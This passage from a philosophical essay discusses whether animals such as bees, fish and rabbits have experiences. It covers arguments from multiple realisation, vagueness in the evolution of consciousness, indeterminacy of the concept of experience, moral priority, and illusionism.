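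Even a clear winner would not have settled much about bees, because the predictions concerned regions of the human cortex. If the workspace theory had passed every test, we would still not know how small a workspace can be. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Results from mice should apply fairly well to rabbits.

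### Michel's circle

Even if neuroscientists agreed on what pain is in the human brain, they would still have to decide whether a different brain could produce it in another way. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisation. For example, two corkscrews may work differently, but both are corkscrews because both remove corks. When Key argued in 2016 that fish feel no pain because they have no cortex, eight of the forty published commentaries replied in some form that a different brain structure might produce pain. One pointed out that birds need feathers to fly but bats do not.

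Michel asks where this reasoning should stop. In one nineteenth-century experiment, a headless frog that had lost the foot it was using to wipe acid off its thigh eventually used the other one. If pain can occur in unfamiliar ways, perhaps it can occur in a frog's spinal cord, or in a single-celled paramecium that backs away from salt. To exclude these cases but keep fish or bees, we need a condition that a creature must meet to feel pain, such as having a brain. But then we go round in a circle, much like the one Block described for Data:

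1. To know whether a brain is necessary for pain, we must check whether every creature that feels pain has one.
2. To check this, we must already know which creatures feel pain.
3. But that is what we wanted the condition to tell us.

People who deny that fish feel pain face the same circularity, since they can show that a cortex is necessary for pain in humans but not that it is necessary in fish. Their opponents can't prove that pain has more than one physical basis either, because they would need a creature with a very different brain that we already knew to be in pain. Michel recommends staying agnostic about fish unless we find something in them that we know is enough for experience.

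Researchers sometimes escape from circles like this one. To test whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, you need a thermometer you already trust. In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault got round this problem by checking whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another and rejecting the kinds that disagreed. Researchers who study animal minds could similarly check whether evidence from anatomy, learning and masking points to the same animals. If it did, that would show that the animals share something, but it might be flexible information processing rather than experience.

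Michel allows that a functional definition of pain would also break the circle, because we could then look for a state with that function in a fish or a bee, just as we can check whether a tool removes corks. Tye thinks experiences can be defined in roughly this way. Michel assumes that what makes a state pain is how it feels, and that nobody has yet reduced this to a function. So a materialist can break the circle only by taking a side in the argument about qualia.

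### A failure of materialism?

Klein and Barron compare the study of consciousness today to the study of vital forces before modern physiology, when researchers lacked the concepts they needed. The field does look young, since, as Chittka and colleagues say, researchers don't agree even for humans on which combination of abilities and brain activity produces consciousness. But biologists argued for decades about whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and nobody took this as evidence that heredity was not physical. Dualists such as Chalmers, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, think that experience accompanies certain brain processes, so they also have to find out which ones.

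The comparison with genes is also less reassuring because nobody can see whether a bee has experiences. When Oswald Avery's team showed in 1944 that DNA could pass a trait from one strain of bacteria to another, they could see under a microscope whether the descendants had it. Further experiments on people may well eliminate some theories of consciousness, but they cannot by themselves show how far any remaining theory applies to other brains. Papineau and Carruthers doubt that any theory could settle that question.

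Like Block's difficulty with Data, this limits what materialists can find out but does not show that they are wrong. Type-B materialists can expect such a limit, while Tye and other functionalists think we could recognise pain in a bee once we had the right definition of pain.

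## Could experience have begun gradually in evolution?

A rabbit's maternal line goes back more than half a billion years to a small sea creature without neurons. Each animal in that line was about as similar to her mother as a young rabbit is to hers today. The rabbit can feel a burn, and most people think the sea creature felt nothing. If every animal in the line either had experiences or had none, then one of them was the first to feel anything, and her mother, who was almost exactly like her, felt nothing.

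Some philosophers use this puzzle to argue against materialism:

1. Whether a creature has any experience at all is never a borderline matter.
2. Every physical or functional property that might be experience has borderline cases.
3. So experience is none of those properties.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases, in which it neither definitely applies nor definitely fails to apply. "Bald" is vague because a man with thin hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting his hairs would not settle the matter. A term with no borderline cases, such as "exactly equal to four", is sharp.

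Premise 2 is hard to deny. Tye (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, tests it on Crick and Koch's proposal about neural oscillations. Experience cannot be both oscillation at exactly 40 hertz and oscillation at exactly 40.0001 hertz, because these are different properties, and nothing favours one over the other. The proposal must therefore be about oscillation at roughly 40 hertz, and some frequencies are neither definitely close enough to 40 nor definitely too far away. Workspace theories have the same problem, because broadcasting comes in degrees. Integrated information theory could draw a sharp line between systems with zero phi and systems with any phi above zero, but Tye points out that thermometers would then be conscious. If experience instead takes a large amount of phi, the boundary is vague again.

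Even the concept of a neocortex has a vague boundary. Birch expects that while the layers of the neocortex were evolving, some animals had a cortex that was neither clearly layered nor clearly unlayered. He doubts that better science will replace such concepts with sharp ones, because evolution mostly changes structures in tiny steps.

Michael Antony argued in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp and correct, common versions of both materialism and dualism are false. Many dualists think that a law of nature links experience to some complex physical process. If that process has vague boundaries and experience does not, the law would have to make experience appear at an arbitrary point.

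### A dim light is still on

Premise 1 rests on an intuition that many philosophers share. Eric Schwitzgebel, in his blog post *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009), doubts that there is a sharp line between animals with experience and animals without it, but cannot make sense of the alternative. He can picture a man going gradually bald, or a bottle that is only partly in a backpack because it is half melted or hanging out. He cannot picture a creature for which it is vague whether it has experience. Antony calls this the "intuition of sharpness".

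Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares experience to a light. A light may be bright or dim, but if it gives off any light at all, it is on. Some ancestor of the rabbit may have felt only a faint pressure on one side of its body. That would be a very limited experience, but definitely an experience. A borderline case would be an animal for which it was neither true nor false that it felt anything.

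People sometimes offer confused experiences as borderline cases of experience. Suppose a dentist starts drilling before the anaesthetic has fully worked, and you can't say whether you feel pain or only pressure. Tye says you clearly feel something, even if it is unclear what. A harder case is a person with headphones who listens for quieter and quieter sounds until she is no longer sure she hears any. Tye thinks she still hears something, namely silence. He cites a 2023 experiment in which people judged one long sound to be longer than two short ones with the same total length. They made the same mistake about silences, which suggests they were hearing those too. But even if hearing silence is not an experience, the listener can feel the headphones on her ears, so she was never close to having no experience.

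In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Antony tried to explain why no example of a borderline case of experience works. To conceive of a borderline case of baldness, you imagine a series of men with less and less hair. Antony thinks that experience has nothing comparable to vary. If you vary how things feel, you already assume that there is experience, and if you vary the brain, you assume a theory of what experience is.

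Simon gives a more general argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. If something is a borderline case of a term, some description of it would show a competent speaker why. For example, "5 feet 10 inches" shows why a man is borderline tall in a room of ordinary European men.
2. If zombies are conceivable, then any purely physical description of a creature is compatible with its having no experience at all, so it cannot show that the creature is a borderline case.
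3. Other descriptions, such as that of a person slowly falling asleep, are compatible with a sharp cut-off that we have failed to notice.
4. So no creature is a borderline case of having experience.

Type-B materialists cannot answer Simon with their usual reply to the zombie argument, because he needs only the claim that zombies are conceivable, which they accept. He allows an exception for Russellian monism, because if we learned the hidden nature of matter, we might acquire concepts that let us recognise a borderline case.

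### Was there a first animal that felt?

A materialist could keep premise 1 and accept that there was a first animal with experience. Perhaps brains changed gradually until experience suddenly began, just as water cools steadily and then freezes. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, says that a sudden switch in experience seems dualistic if the underlying biology changed smoothly, but would not be dualistic if the biology also changed suddenly, as water does when it freezes.

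The comparison has limits. Schwitzgebel (2023) points out in *Borderline consciousness* that even freezing water and snapping beams pass through intermediate states if you look closely enough, whereas premise 1 rules out borderline experience even for an instant.

He adds a dilemma. When water freezes, many of its properties change at once, so that you can cut it into blocks or rest a coin on it. If experience began like that, we would expect many abilities to arrive together. But animals' abilities form nearly a continuum, and nobody has found a moment when a fetus or a baby suddenly changes in every way. Falling asleep isn't a clear example of such a change either, because people also report dreams from the stages of sleep in which vivid dreaming is less common. If experience can instead begin while almost nothing else changes, it seems to do almost nothing, since the first animal to feel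 a burn would have pulled away just as her mother did without feeling it.

One answer is that the first experience was very slight. Schwitzgebel calls this the "luminous penny" view, because a person with one penny is hardly better off than a person with none, but definitely has some money. He asks which animal would have so little experience. A lizard has good eyesight, so if it feels anything, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. Ants and snails also have more than minimal senses. The search for minimal experience therefore leads towards systems as simple as thermostats.

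This objection assumes that an animal that feels anything feels most of what it senses. Blindsight suggests otherwise, so an early animal might have sensed a great deal and felt only one thing. But a defender of the threshold still has to explain why adding one connection between neurons produced experience where there had been none. A type-B materialist could reply that experience is identical to some exactly defined process and that this identity has no explanation. This reply is consistent, but no evidence could favour that process over one that differed from it by a single connection.

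The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that even "bald" has an exact cut-off, though nobody can know where it is. Anyone who agrees will reject premise 2 for every property and will find an unknowable cut-off for experience no stranger than the one for baldness. Most materialists who worry about this argument are unwilling to accept his view.

### Borderline experience

By 2023 Schwitzgebel had concluded that borderline experience exists. He sees only four possibilities: nothing has experience, everything does, there is a sharp boundary, or there are borderline cases. He rejects the first two as highly counterintuitive and the sharp boundary for the reasons above.

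Schwitzgebel also explains why we cannot imagine a borderline case of experience. When we try, we ask what it would be like to be the creature, but there is nothing it is definitely like to be a borderline case. We end up imagining either a dim feeling, which is a definite experience, or a blank, which is no experience at all. He compares this to looking at a crowd through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald. You would see nobody who was borderline bald, even if the crowd included some.

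David Papineau makes a similar point in his review of Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*. Nagel distinguished between imagining an experience from the inside, by putting yourself into a state that resembles it, and imagining it from the outside. If you tried to imagine a borderline experience from the inside, you would be borderline successful at best. But you can easily imagine, from the outside, a brain that only just broadcasts its information, and if experience is broadcasting, you have imagined a borderline case.

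We would fail to imagine borderline experience from the inside whether or not it existed, so our failure is little evidence against it. Tye answers that we don't merely find borderline cases hard to imagine but know by reflection that there are none, as we know that no surface can be red and green all over. He thinks that if we were mistaken in picturing experience as sharply bounded, we could imagine being wrong about it, as we can imagine discovering that gold isn't yellow. But Schwitzgebel's filter gives another explanation of why we can't imagine being wrong.

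Vitalism offers a parallel. Anyone who believed in a vital force would have thought that a thing either had it or lacked it, so nothing could be borderline alive. Biologists now accept viruses as borderline cases. Tye replies that "living" just means having enough features such as growth and reproduction, whereas "conscious" has no such definition. He says that if we replaced our concept of experience with a vague functional one, we would be talking about something else. Papineau thinks this misses the suggestion that we have been right that experience exists but wrong to associate it with something non-physical.

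Simon's argument needs a different answer, because it does not depend on imagining anything from the inside. Schwitzgebel denies that people who use a concept well must be able to recognise its borderline cases. In 1500 people used the words "gold" and "alive" successfully without knowing much about gold or life. They might have thought that gold shaded gradually into lead and that life had a sharp boundary, and they would have been wrong about both. Type-B materialists have a further reply. They already hold that we cannot tell from a physical description even that a creature definitely feels pain, so it is no surprise that we cannot identify a borderline case from one. They still have to accept the odd result that we can recognise definite experience in ourselves, but nobody can identify a borderline case either from the inside or from a physical description.

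Godfrey-Smith also thinks experience was once partly present and partly absent. He leans towards an older view on which experience is what it feels like to be a system that senses, remembers and acts, so it comes into being gradually as those abilities do. On many newer theories, experience needs some extra process. He finds it a little implausible that life feels like nothing until a late addition such as working memory evolves, though he admits this is not a strong argument. He also describes human experience as a broad profile. When a driver is thinking about tomorrow, the road, the shape of the seat, her mood and the hours since her last meal still affect how things feel to her.

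An animal's profile might have far fewer features than a driver's. Simon and Tye can agree that experience became richer over time, so a profile's growth from one feature to many is not in itself a case of borderline experience. To reject premise 1, a gradualist has to say that the first feature was once neither definitely felt nor definitely unfelt.

One objection is that if experience had borderline cases, some definite experiences would be closer to the border than others, but a faint itch seems just as definitely felt as a burn. Schwitzgebel replies that a category can have borderline cases even if its clear members all belong to it equally. Cars, bicycles and buses are all equally vehicles, for example, but a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline vehicle.

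### Tye's extra ingredient

Tye once thought experience could be vague, but he now accepts premise 1. He also finds it hard to believe that something sharp and non-physical suddenly appeared during evolution. In his 2021 book he concluded that one ingredient of experience, which he calls consciousness*, had been there all along. He thinks quarks, electrons and other basic particles all have this property, which is either present or absent and has no varieties.

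Tye explains the idea by comparing beliefs with desires. Believing that it will rain and wanting it to rain both represent rain, but something else makes one a belief and the other a desire. Similarly, he thinks that an experience of red represents red and also has consciousness*, which makes it an experience. A quark represents nothing, so it has consciousness* without being conscious. In the brain, states that represent things acquire consciousness* from the particles they consist of, but only if they are definitely in a global workspace. Tye compares this to graceful dancers, who look graceful as a group only in some arrangements. He still held this view in May 2025, when he checked a summary of it for Closer To Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness*.

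This is a partial form of panpsychism, since Tye thinks rocks and trees have no experiences. According to *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), another post by Schwitzgebel, Tye argues in his book that honeybees have experiences and box jellyfish do not.

Papineau objects that it can be vague whether the brain's parts have the right arrangement, so it would be just as arbitrary for one borderline arrangement to acquire consciousness* but not the next. Tye replies by comparing this to a nightclub that admits only good-looking people. Somebody who is borderline good-looking does not get in, so everybody is either inside or outside. But it can also be a borderline matter whether somebody is definitely good-looking, and then the person's face doesn't determine what the doorman should decide. In the line of ancestors, there would still be a mother whose brain states lacked consciousness*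 and a daughter whose brain states had it. So although Tye adds a new property to every particle in the universe, his view has the same arbitrary threshold as materialism.

P. D. Magnus raised a related difficulty in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. Suppose some electrons from deep space lack consciousness* and gradually replace the ones in your body. Replacing one would surely not make you unconscious, but it is unclear how many replacements would.

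### How large is the grey zone?

Even if borderline experience is possible, Birch thinks that few or no living animals need to have it. The intermediate animals in the rabbit's ancestry are extinct, and every living mammal definitely has a neocortex. He also argues that good scientific categories follow natural divisions, so if most animals were borderline cases of a proposed category, that would be a reason to look for a better one. He therefore calls this kind of vagueness mild, and worries much more about whether "experience" refers to a functional property or a neuronal one.

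His point is most convincing if experience requires a neocortex. If it requires a workspace or flexible learning, the gaps between living species are smaller. Schwitzgebel suggests that land snails might be borderline cases if experience requires the kind of learning that bees have and simple sea slugs apparently lack. There may also be borderline cases within a single life, because every rabbit begins as a fertilised egg and its brain develops in small steps. Schwitzgebel's other possible cases include the moments between dreamless sleep and dreaming, and looking at pictures shown so briefly that people can't tell whether they saw them.

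Some philosophers conclude that researchers should stop looking for a line between animals that feel and animals that do not. *Drawing the boundaries of animal sentience* (Veit and Huebner, 2020) criticises animal research for assuming that a clear line exists. *Where Does Sentience Begin?* (Veit, 2026) repeats the criticism and traces the options to a letter Descartes wrote in 1646. Descartes thought it absurd that all animals should feel, because that would include oysters and sponges. He also rejected the idea that only some do, partly because any required degree of complexity would be arbitrary, and concluded that only humans feel anything.

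In his second step, Descartes assumes that if some animals feel and others don't, there must be an exact point where feeling begins. Someone who accepts borderline cases can say that rabbits definitely feel and sponges definitely don't, without naming such a point. Godfrey-Smith makes the same argument about height, which comes in degrees, but that doesn't mean many more people count as tall.

In *Confidence Levels or Degrees of Sentience?*, Veit goes further and argues that sentience has many dimensions, which researchers should study with many methods. This is a sensible way to compare animals that feel something, but it does not replace the question of which animals do, because an animal with no experience has none on any dimension. Our uncertainty about bees also does not show that they are borderline cases. They may definitely feel a burn or definitely feel nothing, just as a man may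 have a full head of hair under a hat that keeps us from seeing it.

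## Could there be no fact about whether an insect feels anything?

Some philosophers think there may be no fact about whether a bee feels a burn, even if the bee is not an ordinary borderline case. This differs from not knowing whether a man wearing a hat is bald, where there is usually a fact that we can't see. They direct their argument at type-B materialism, the view that experience is physical but that reasoning alone cannot show this. Two of the argument's main proponents, David Papineau and Peter Carruthers, are type-B materialists themselves and accept the conclusion.

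### Two properties that always go together

Suppose brain scientists have finished studying pain in people and want to say which physical property it is. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau explains how they could rule out some candidates. Nerve activity that occurs only in stabbing pains cannot be pain itself, because people feel other kinds of pain. Activity that also occurs when people feel harmless warmth is too general. The results may be surprising, since people who take morphine for an existing pain sometimes say they still feel it but no longer mind.

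Papineau thinks that more than one candidate for what experience is will always remain. Birch, who applies the argument to animals, calls two of them F and N. F is a function, such as broadcasting information to many parts of the brain. N is the set of neurons that perform that function in people, perhaps certain cells in the prefrontal cortex together with the burst of activity they set off elsewhere. F and N always occur together in people, so people's reports can't show which of them is experience.

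In other animals, N and F may not occur together. Birch thinks that N probably depends on the neocortex, which only mammals have, whereas F might be much more widespread. Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist, has written that he would not be surprised to find the same sort of workspace in all mammals and probably in many birds and fish. If bees have a workspace too, it runs on very different neurons.

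Even if a bee could talk, its reports would not settle the question. Papineau imagines a "silicon doppelganger" which, like Block's android Data, is organised as we are but made of different material. Its organisation makes it say "I am in pain" when pricked, so its words are no evidence about whether pain is the organisation or the material. He makes the same point about people by imagining that men and women had different neurons doing the same computations for pain. Women could trust each other's reports, but they could not rule out that men meant something else by "pain".

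Block assumed there was a fact about Data that we could not discover. Papineau thinks there is no fact to discover, because nothing about our concept of experience settles whether it refers to F or to N. He says it would be a mistake to conclude that there is no fact just because we cannot find an answer.

### What the concept refers to

What we believe about a thing usually helps determine what our word for it refers to. Your word "platypus" refers to platypuses partly because you believe that they are mammals that lay eggs. People who know almost nothing about arthritis can still refer to it, because they use the word as doctors do.

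Birch argues that type-B materialists can rely on neither of these. We tend to believe that experience is intrinsic, private and impossible to explain physically, but type-B materialists think that many of these beliefs are false. There are no experts to defer to either, since a textbook on consciousness can only point readers back to their own experiences. What remains is the way we apply the concept to ourselves. You apply it to your seeing a blue sky and not to your digesting breakfast, so it refers to whatever physical property the first state has and the second lacks. The argument then goes like this:

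1. If type-B materialism is true, our concept of experience refers to the physical property shared by all and only those states of ours to which we would apply it.
2. In people, F and N both fit this description.
3. Nothing else about the concept, or about how we use it, favours one over the other.
4. So it is indeterminate whether the concept refers to F or to N.
5. Insects may have F without N.
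6. If they do, there is no fact about whether they have experiences.

If N is common to all mammals, as Birch allows it may be, a rabbit has experiences on either reading. If N exists only in primates, rabbits are in the same position as bees. An animal with neither F nor N definitely has no experiences.

When bees weigh remembered heat against remembered sugar, that is some evidence that they have a function like F. But if the argument is right, even a great deal of such evidence could show at most that there is no fact about whether bees feel anything. Experiments could settle the question only by showing that bees lack F, in which case bees feel nothing.

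Papineau compares "pain" with an old Arctic word for whale oil, an example he takes from Block. Traders later introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked just like whale oil. The word applied to the new product if it referred to anything with the right look and uses, but not if it referred only to a substance that came from whales. People's earlier use of the word probably didn't settle which it meant, because until then everything with that look and those uses had come from whales. The unsettled question is which kind of property the word refers to, not where to draw a line along a scale, as with baldness. According to *No way into Moggy's mind*, a Times Higher Education review of an earlier book by Papineau, he thinks even an omniscient God could not decide whether octopuses really feel pain.

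Most people will feel that the comparison leaves something out. Once we know where the new oil came from and how it burns, it would be silly to keep asking whether it is *really* whale oil, but it does not seem silly to keep asking whether the doppelganger is really in pain. Papineau thinks the cases seem different only because we unthinkingly picture pain as something beyond any physical property. He thinks we picture it this way because phenomenal concepts quote the experiences they refer to, which makes other ways of thinking about an experience seem to leave it out.

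He also denies that the doppelganger's own state is indefinite. It feels however it feels, and the only unsettled question is whether the human word "pain" applies to it. This is plausible for pain, because the doppelganger might have an unfamiliar feeling that is only somewhat like ours. It is much harder to accept for experience in general, where the question is whether there is any feeling to classify. Papineau resorts to the phrase "mode of being", which he applies to slugs, plants and stones as well as people, and says he sees no reason why the words "like something to be" should divide these into two groups. This will not satisfy a reader who thinks that there is either something it is like to be a bee or nothing, because whether such a division exists is the point in dispute.

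### That sort of neighbourhood

Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In The Brains Blog's *5. The Positive Semantic Argument*, he imagines someone moving to a new city who visits one part of it and exclaims, "This is the sort of neighborhood where we should live!" She may be responding to several features and be unable to list them, and she can't learn from a dictionary or an expert what she means by "this sort". Yet it makes sense to ask whether another neighbourhood is of the same sort. The answer is yes if someone with exactly her dispositions to judge would say so on seeing it.

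Birch's version shows the connection with F and N. Suppose that, where she lives, the neighbourhoods she calls "that sort" all have little poverty and few guns, and no others have either feature. In another country, some neighbourhoods have little poverty but many guns. We could find out whether these count as "that sort" by showing her pictures of them. Even if we never did, there might be a fact about what she would say.

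Carruthers thinks we form the concept of experience in much the same way, by attending to our own states and thinking of them as "this sort of thing". To ask whether a monkey has experiences is then to ask whether its mind contains states of this sort. By analogy with the neighbourhoods, it does if my dispositions to judge would pick out such a state if they operated in the monkey's mind. But those dispositions require a mind that can reflect on its own states, and Carruthers thinks a monkey's mind cannot. We would have to imagine the monkey with a different kind of mind, so we can learn nothing about the actual monkey from what I would judge there. He concludes that there is no fact about whether the monkey has experiences.

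This conclusion covers rabbits as well as bees, and Carruthers extends it to human infants. According to Birch, Carruthers is mainly worried about the choice between two functions, having some kind of workspace and having a workspace organised like a human one. A rabbit may have the first but surely lacks the second. So Carruthers's argument still applies to rabbits even though they share a neocortex with us, whereas Papineau's may not.

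One reader of the blog objected that the monkey might only lack the *concept* of experience. Carruthers replied that the concept is essentially first-personal, so the question about the monkey has meaning only through the test of what I would judge. This is the weakest step in his argument. We can ask whether a distant rock is the same sort of thing as this one without supposing that anyone could make a judgement from inside the rock. Carruthers would say that the concept of a rock commits us to some underlying nature, and that the concept of experience does not. But someone who thinks "experience" refers to a real kind of process, whatever it turns out to be, will reject the second claim.

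His other argument, in The Brains Blog's *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, starts from the premise that a state either is an experience or is not. In people, broadcasting is also all-or-nothing, because brain activity either crosses a threshold and spreads or dies away. Across species, though, workspaces resemble ours to varying degrees, and the way we apply the concept to ourselves doesn't determine how close the resemblance must be, so any boundary would be one we chose rather than discovered. He adds that this should not trouble us, because if we knew everything about how a honey bee's mind works and how it differs from ours, there would be nothing left to find out.

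Our ordinary concept of experience implies both that it does not come in degrees and that there is always a fact about whether a creature has it. *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, a reply to Carruthers, says he applies a double standard, because he treats the first implication as beyond the reach of science but expects us to give up the second. The paper also says he is too quick to dismiss the possibility that experience depends on a core broadcasting mechanism, which scientists could look for in a rabbit or a bee if it exists.

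### Shea's reply

The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers another way to settle what a concept refers to. In *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* (2012), he argues that a concept refers to whatever property explains why the inferences we make with it succeed. People who knew no chemistry could see one sample of water dissolve sugar and expect the next sample to do the same. They were right because both samples were H2O, so on Shea's view their word "water" referred to H2O, even though they had never thought of water as a chemical.

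Birch applies this to the neighbourhoods. Suppose the woman also says, "It's that sort of neighbourhood, so somebody will soon pick up the litter", and is usually right. If low poverty explains why she is right, and the number of guns has nothing to do with it, "that sort" refers to neighbourhoods with little poverty, even if she hasn't noticed this.

We make similar inferences about experience. I will probably remember seeing something if I saw it consciously, but probably not if I saw it without experience. If I have had colour experiences, I can probably imagine colours. Perhaps F explains why these inferences succeed and N does not, or the other way round.

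Birch doubts that this can work, because N carries out F in people. We can explain why people remember what they consciously see by describing how the workspace passes information to memory, or by describing how one group of neurons affects another. These explanations do not compete the way explanations by poverty and by guns do. To tell whether the concept refers to F or N, we would need successful inferences about creatures that have only F. For example, we might find that when a bee's brain broadcasts a smell, the bee usually remembers it. But this is a successful inference about *experience* only if the bee experienced the smell, which assumes that the concept refers to F. Birch compares this with Michel's circle, in which we need to know which animals feel pain before we can tell what pain requires.

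Shea's paper does not claim to solve this problem. He wanted to show that scientists could discover whether experience ever occurs without access by using many tests, including trace conditioning, and seeing whether the results form one cluster or two. He says that if there is only one cluster, whether experience is the function or what realises it is not a straightforwardly empirical question.

A defender of F could add that if surgeons replaced the neurons in N with other parts that did the same job, people would presumably remember and imagine just as before. The neurons' other features seem to make no difference to the inferences, so F looks like the better explanation. This gives F some advantage but isn't decisive, because we often give good explanations in terms of how a particular mechanism works. Birch allows that Shea's approach may do better against Carruthers. A workspace organised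 in just enough detail to explain our inferences might be a better candidate than a workspace of any kind or one exactly like ours.

### What an animal would be owed

If there is no fact about whether an Arctic word covers petroleum, traders can just choose how to use it. Birch thinks we cannot do the same with "experience", because of what he calls the higher priority principle. Under this principle, interests that register in a being's conscious experience deserve higher moral priority than the same interests in a being that behaves similarly but has no experience. For example, when doctors discover that a patient they thought was permanently unconscious sometimes has experiences, the patient's need for food and water rightly becomes more pressing.

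The principle has two parts because neither experience nor value seems to be enough alone. A brain can apparently register value without feeling anything, as the experiment with thirsty volunteers and hidden faces suggested. An animal whose only experience was of a slight brightness, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, would not obviously deserve more consideration than one with no experience. Birch also considers an imaginary rational being that feels no pleasure or pain but consciously pursues its own projects. It would be wrong to destroy such a being for no reason. Birch therefore requires that a creature experience its successes and failures, whether as good and bad feelings or as awareness of how its goals are going.

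He then argues as follows:

1. The higher priority principle is true.
2. Many animals other than mammals, including insects, have states that represent things as good or bad. Whether their interests register in experience depends on whether those states are conscious.
3. The concept of experience is indeterminate between N, which these animals lack, and F, which many of them have.
4. So for many animals it is indeterminate whether their interests deserve the higher priority.

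We still have to decide what to do with the animals. Birch looks for a rule that would tell us how to act even though our real obligations are unsettled, and he considers four:

- **Choose either way, but be consistent.** You may treat an insect as conscious or as unconscious, provided that you decide similar cases in the same way afterwards. Birch adapts this from the philosopher Robert Williams. It might be tolerable for a few borderline species. But here one arbitrary choice would determine how you treat all birds, fish and insects whenever their interests conflict with a mammal's.
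- **Treat the insect as conscious wherever it might suffer.** This is the most cautious rule, but it makes no distinction between definite and indeterminate cases. If you could save only one of two creatures from torture, the fact that one of them definitely had experiences would count for nothing.
- **Treat it as conscious, but always put definitely conscious animals first.** No number of bees could then outweigh one rabbit.
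- **Treat it as conscious, but give definitely conscious animals extra weight.** Someone would have to decide how much, and Birch sees no non-arbitrary way to do it.

Birch tests these rules by imagining that a species of bird evolves human-level powers of reflection. The birds attend to their own states, form a concept like our concept of experience and attach great moral importance to it. Their concept is indeterminate between F and N*, the bird neurons that perform F. If they may choose either one, they may choose N* and give humans no more priority than unconscious things. If they may favour definite cases, they may favour birds over us, by the same reasoning we use to favour mammals.

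This is a good objection to any rule that favours creatures with our kind of neurons, and it suggests a way out that Birch does not pursue. The birds' choice of N* looks wrong to us because, unless one kind of cell produces an extra feeling, it is hard to see why it should matter morally which cells do the job. A type-B materialist already denies that any does. So she could decide, for moral reasons, to give the higher priority to every animal with F. Bees might then matter a good deal, even though there would be no fact about whether they feel anything.

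But this would replace the higher priority principle with a different one. The original principle is attractive because it seems to matter how things feel to a creature, not just what its brain does with the information. Birch accepts that a materialist may give up the link between experience and priority, though he finds the link very plausible. Carruthers has already given it up. He suggests on OUPblog that concern for animals can rest on sympathy, which requires only that we understand an animal's desires and sufferings from the outside, not that we imagine how it feels.

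### If nothing has qualia

Illusionists hold that qualia do not exist, in people or in any other animal. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish says most theories treat consciousness as real and try to explain how it arises, whereas he wants to explain why it seems to exist. The best-known predecessor of this view is Dennett, whose thought experiment about coffee tasters was meant to undermine the traditional idea of qualia.

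Critics say that illusionism refutes itself, since an illusion of pain already hurts. Dung (2022), in *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?*, answers that "seem" has two meanings. "It seems to me that p" can describe how an experience feels, or it can mean only that I am inclined to believe p. Illusionists use the second sense. They say we believe our states have felt qualities because those states have *quasi-phenomenal* properties, which are physical properties that introspection typically mistakes for felt qualities. On this view, the pain of a burned hand has whatever property makes you judge that it has a felt quality, and that property has all the usual effects on what you want and do.

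Dung thinks illusionists should not answer questions about animal experience by saying that nobody has qualia, so bees have none either. People ask which animals have experiences partly because they want to know how to treat them, and a claim that applies equally to every animal, including humans, cannot guide them. An illusionist should instead ask which animals have quasi-phenomenal properties, a question that illusionism leaves open.

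This works only if quasi-phenomenal properties matter morally, and Dung gives several reasons to think they do. When your foot hurts, you judge that *this*, whatever it is, is really bad. If it turns out to be a physical state that you misdescribe, your judgement was about that state. We also think that a person in constant agony is badly off even if the agony has no further consequences. If illusionism is true, such people have never had qualia, but it would be absurd to conclude that they were fine. If quasi-phenomenal properties didn't matter, we would have to say that nothing is good or bad, or that torture is much less bad than we thought.

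Those are reasons for an illusionist to accept Dung's proposal, but a critic can use the same examples against illusionism. If agony is bad because of how it feels, and illusionists say it doesn't feel like anything in that sense, the critic may instead conclude that illusionists are wrong.

A harder problem for animals is that the illusion seems to require introspection. Frankish says that our inner life is a form of introspective self-awareness that creates the illusion. If being subject to the illusion is what matters, bees are probably excluded, and rabbits may be as well. Dung denies that an animal has to introspect. A rabbit with a burn might be in the same kind of state that people misrepresent as having a felt quality, without representing that state at all. He admits that this needs more work, and notes that some readers take Dennett to restrict consciousness to humans or even to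 people with language.

Dung expects quasi-phenomenal properties to be a mixed collection, perhaps including certain ways of perceiving, attending, wanting and reacting emotionally. Bees might have some and lack others. Some of these properties are probably ancient, so illusionism could even support the view that almost every animal has a simple form of what we call experience. Dung also suggests that we may have to revise the concept to serve science and ethics better, leaving out features that are useful to neither.

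If quasi-phenomenal properties are whatever our concept of experience tracks, it tracks both F and N, and an illusionist has no more reason than a type-B materialist to say that it tracks only one. But an illusionist can more comfortably admit that we are choosing a definition. Christopher Devlin Brown and David Papineau argue in *Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism* that the two camps do not really disagree. Illusionists conclude that there are no experiences because they think an experience would have to be non-physical, whereas type-B materialists do not require this. Brown and Papineau think the word "consciousness" was never precise enough to make either camp right.

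### A refutation or a price?

An opponent of materialism can reverse the argument, claiming that type-B materialism is false because it implies that there may be no fact about whether a bee feels a burn, when there must be one.

A type-B materialist will ask how her opponent knows that there must be a fact about whether a bee feels anything. If feeling were an extra, non-physical property, the bee would presumably either have it or lack it. But the materialist rejects that property, and if Papineau is right about why we find it so natural to believe in, she can also explain why we feel so sure that there is a fact. On her view, this certainty is left over from dualism, so it cannot be used to prove dualism.

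That reply would be stronger if only dualists were certain. Block thinks experience probably has a scientific nature, yet he still assumes there is a fact about Data. Many biologists who test bees assume the same about bees. Each of us also knows there is a fact in our own case, and "Does it hurt?" seems to mean the same thing about the bee as about you. The type-B materialist has to say that the question has a definite answer for you only because F and N happen to occur together in your brain.

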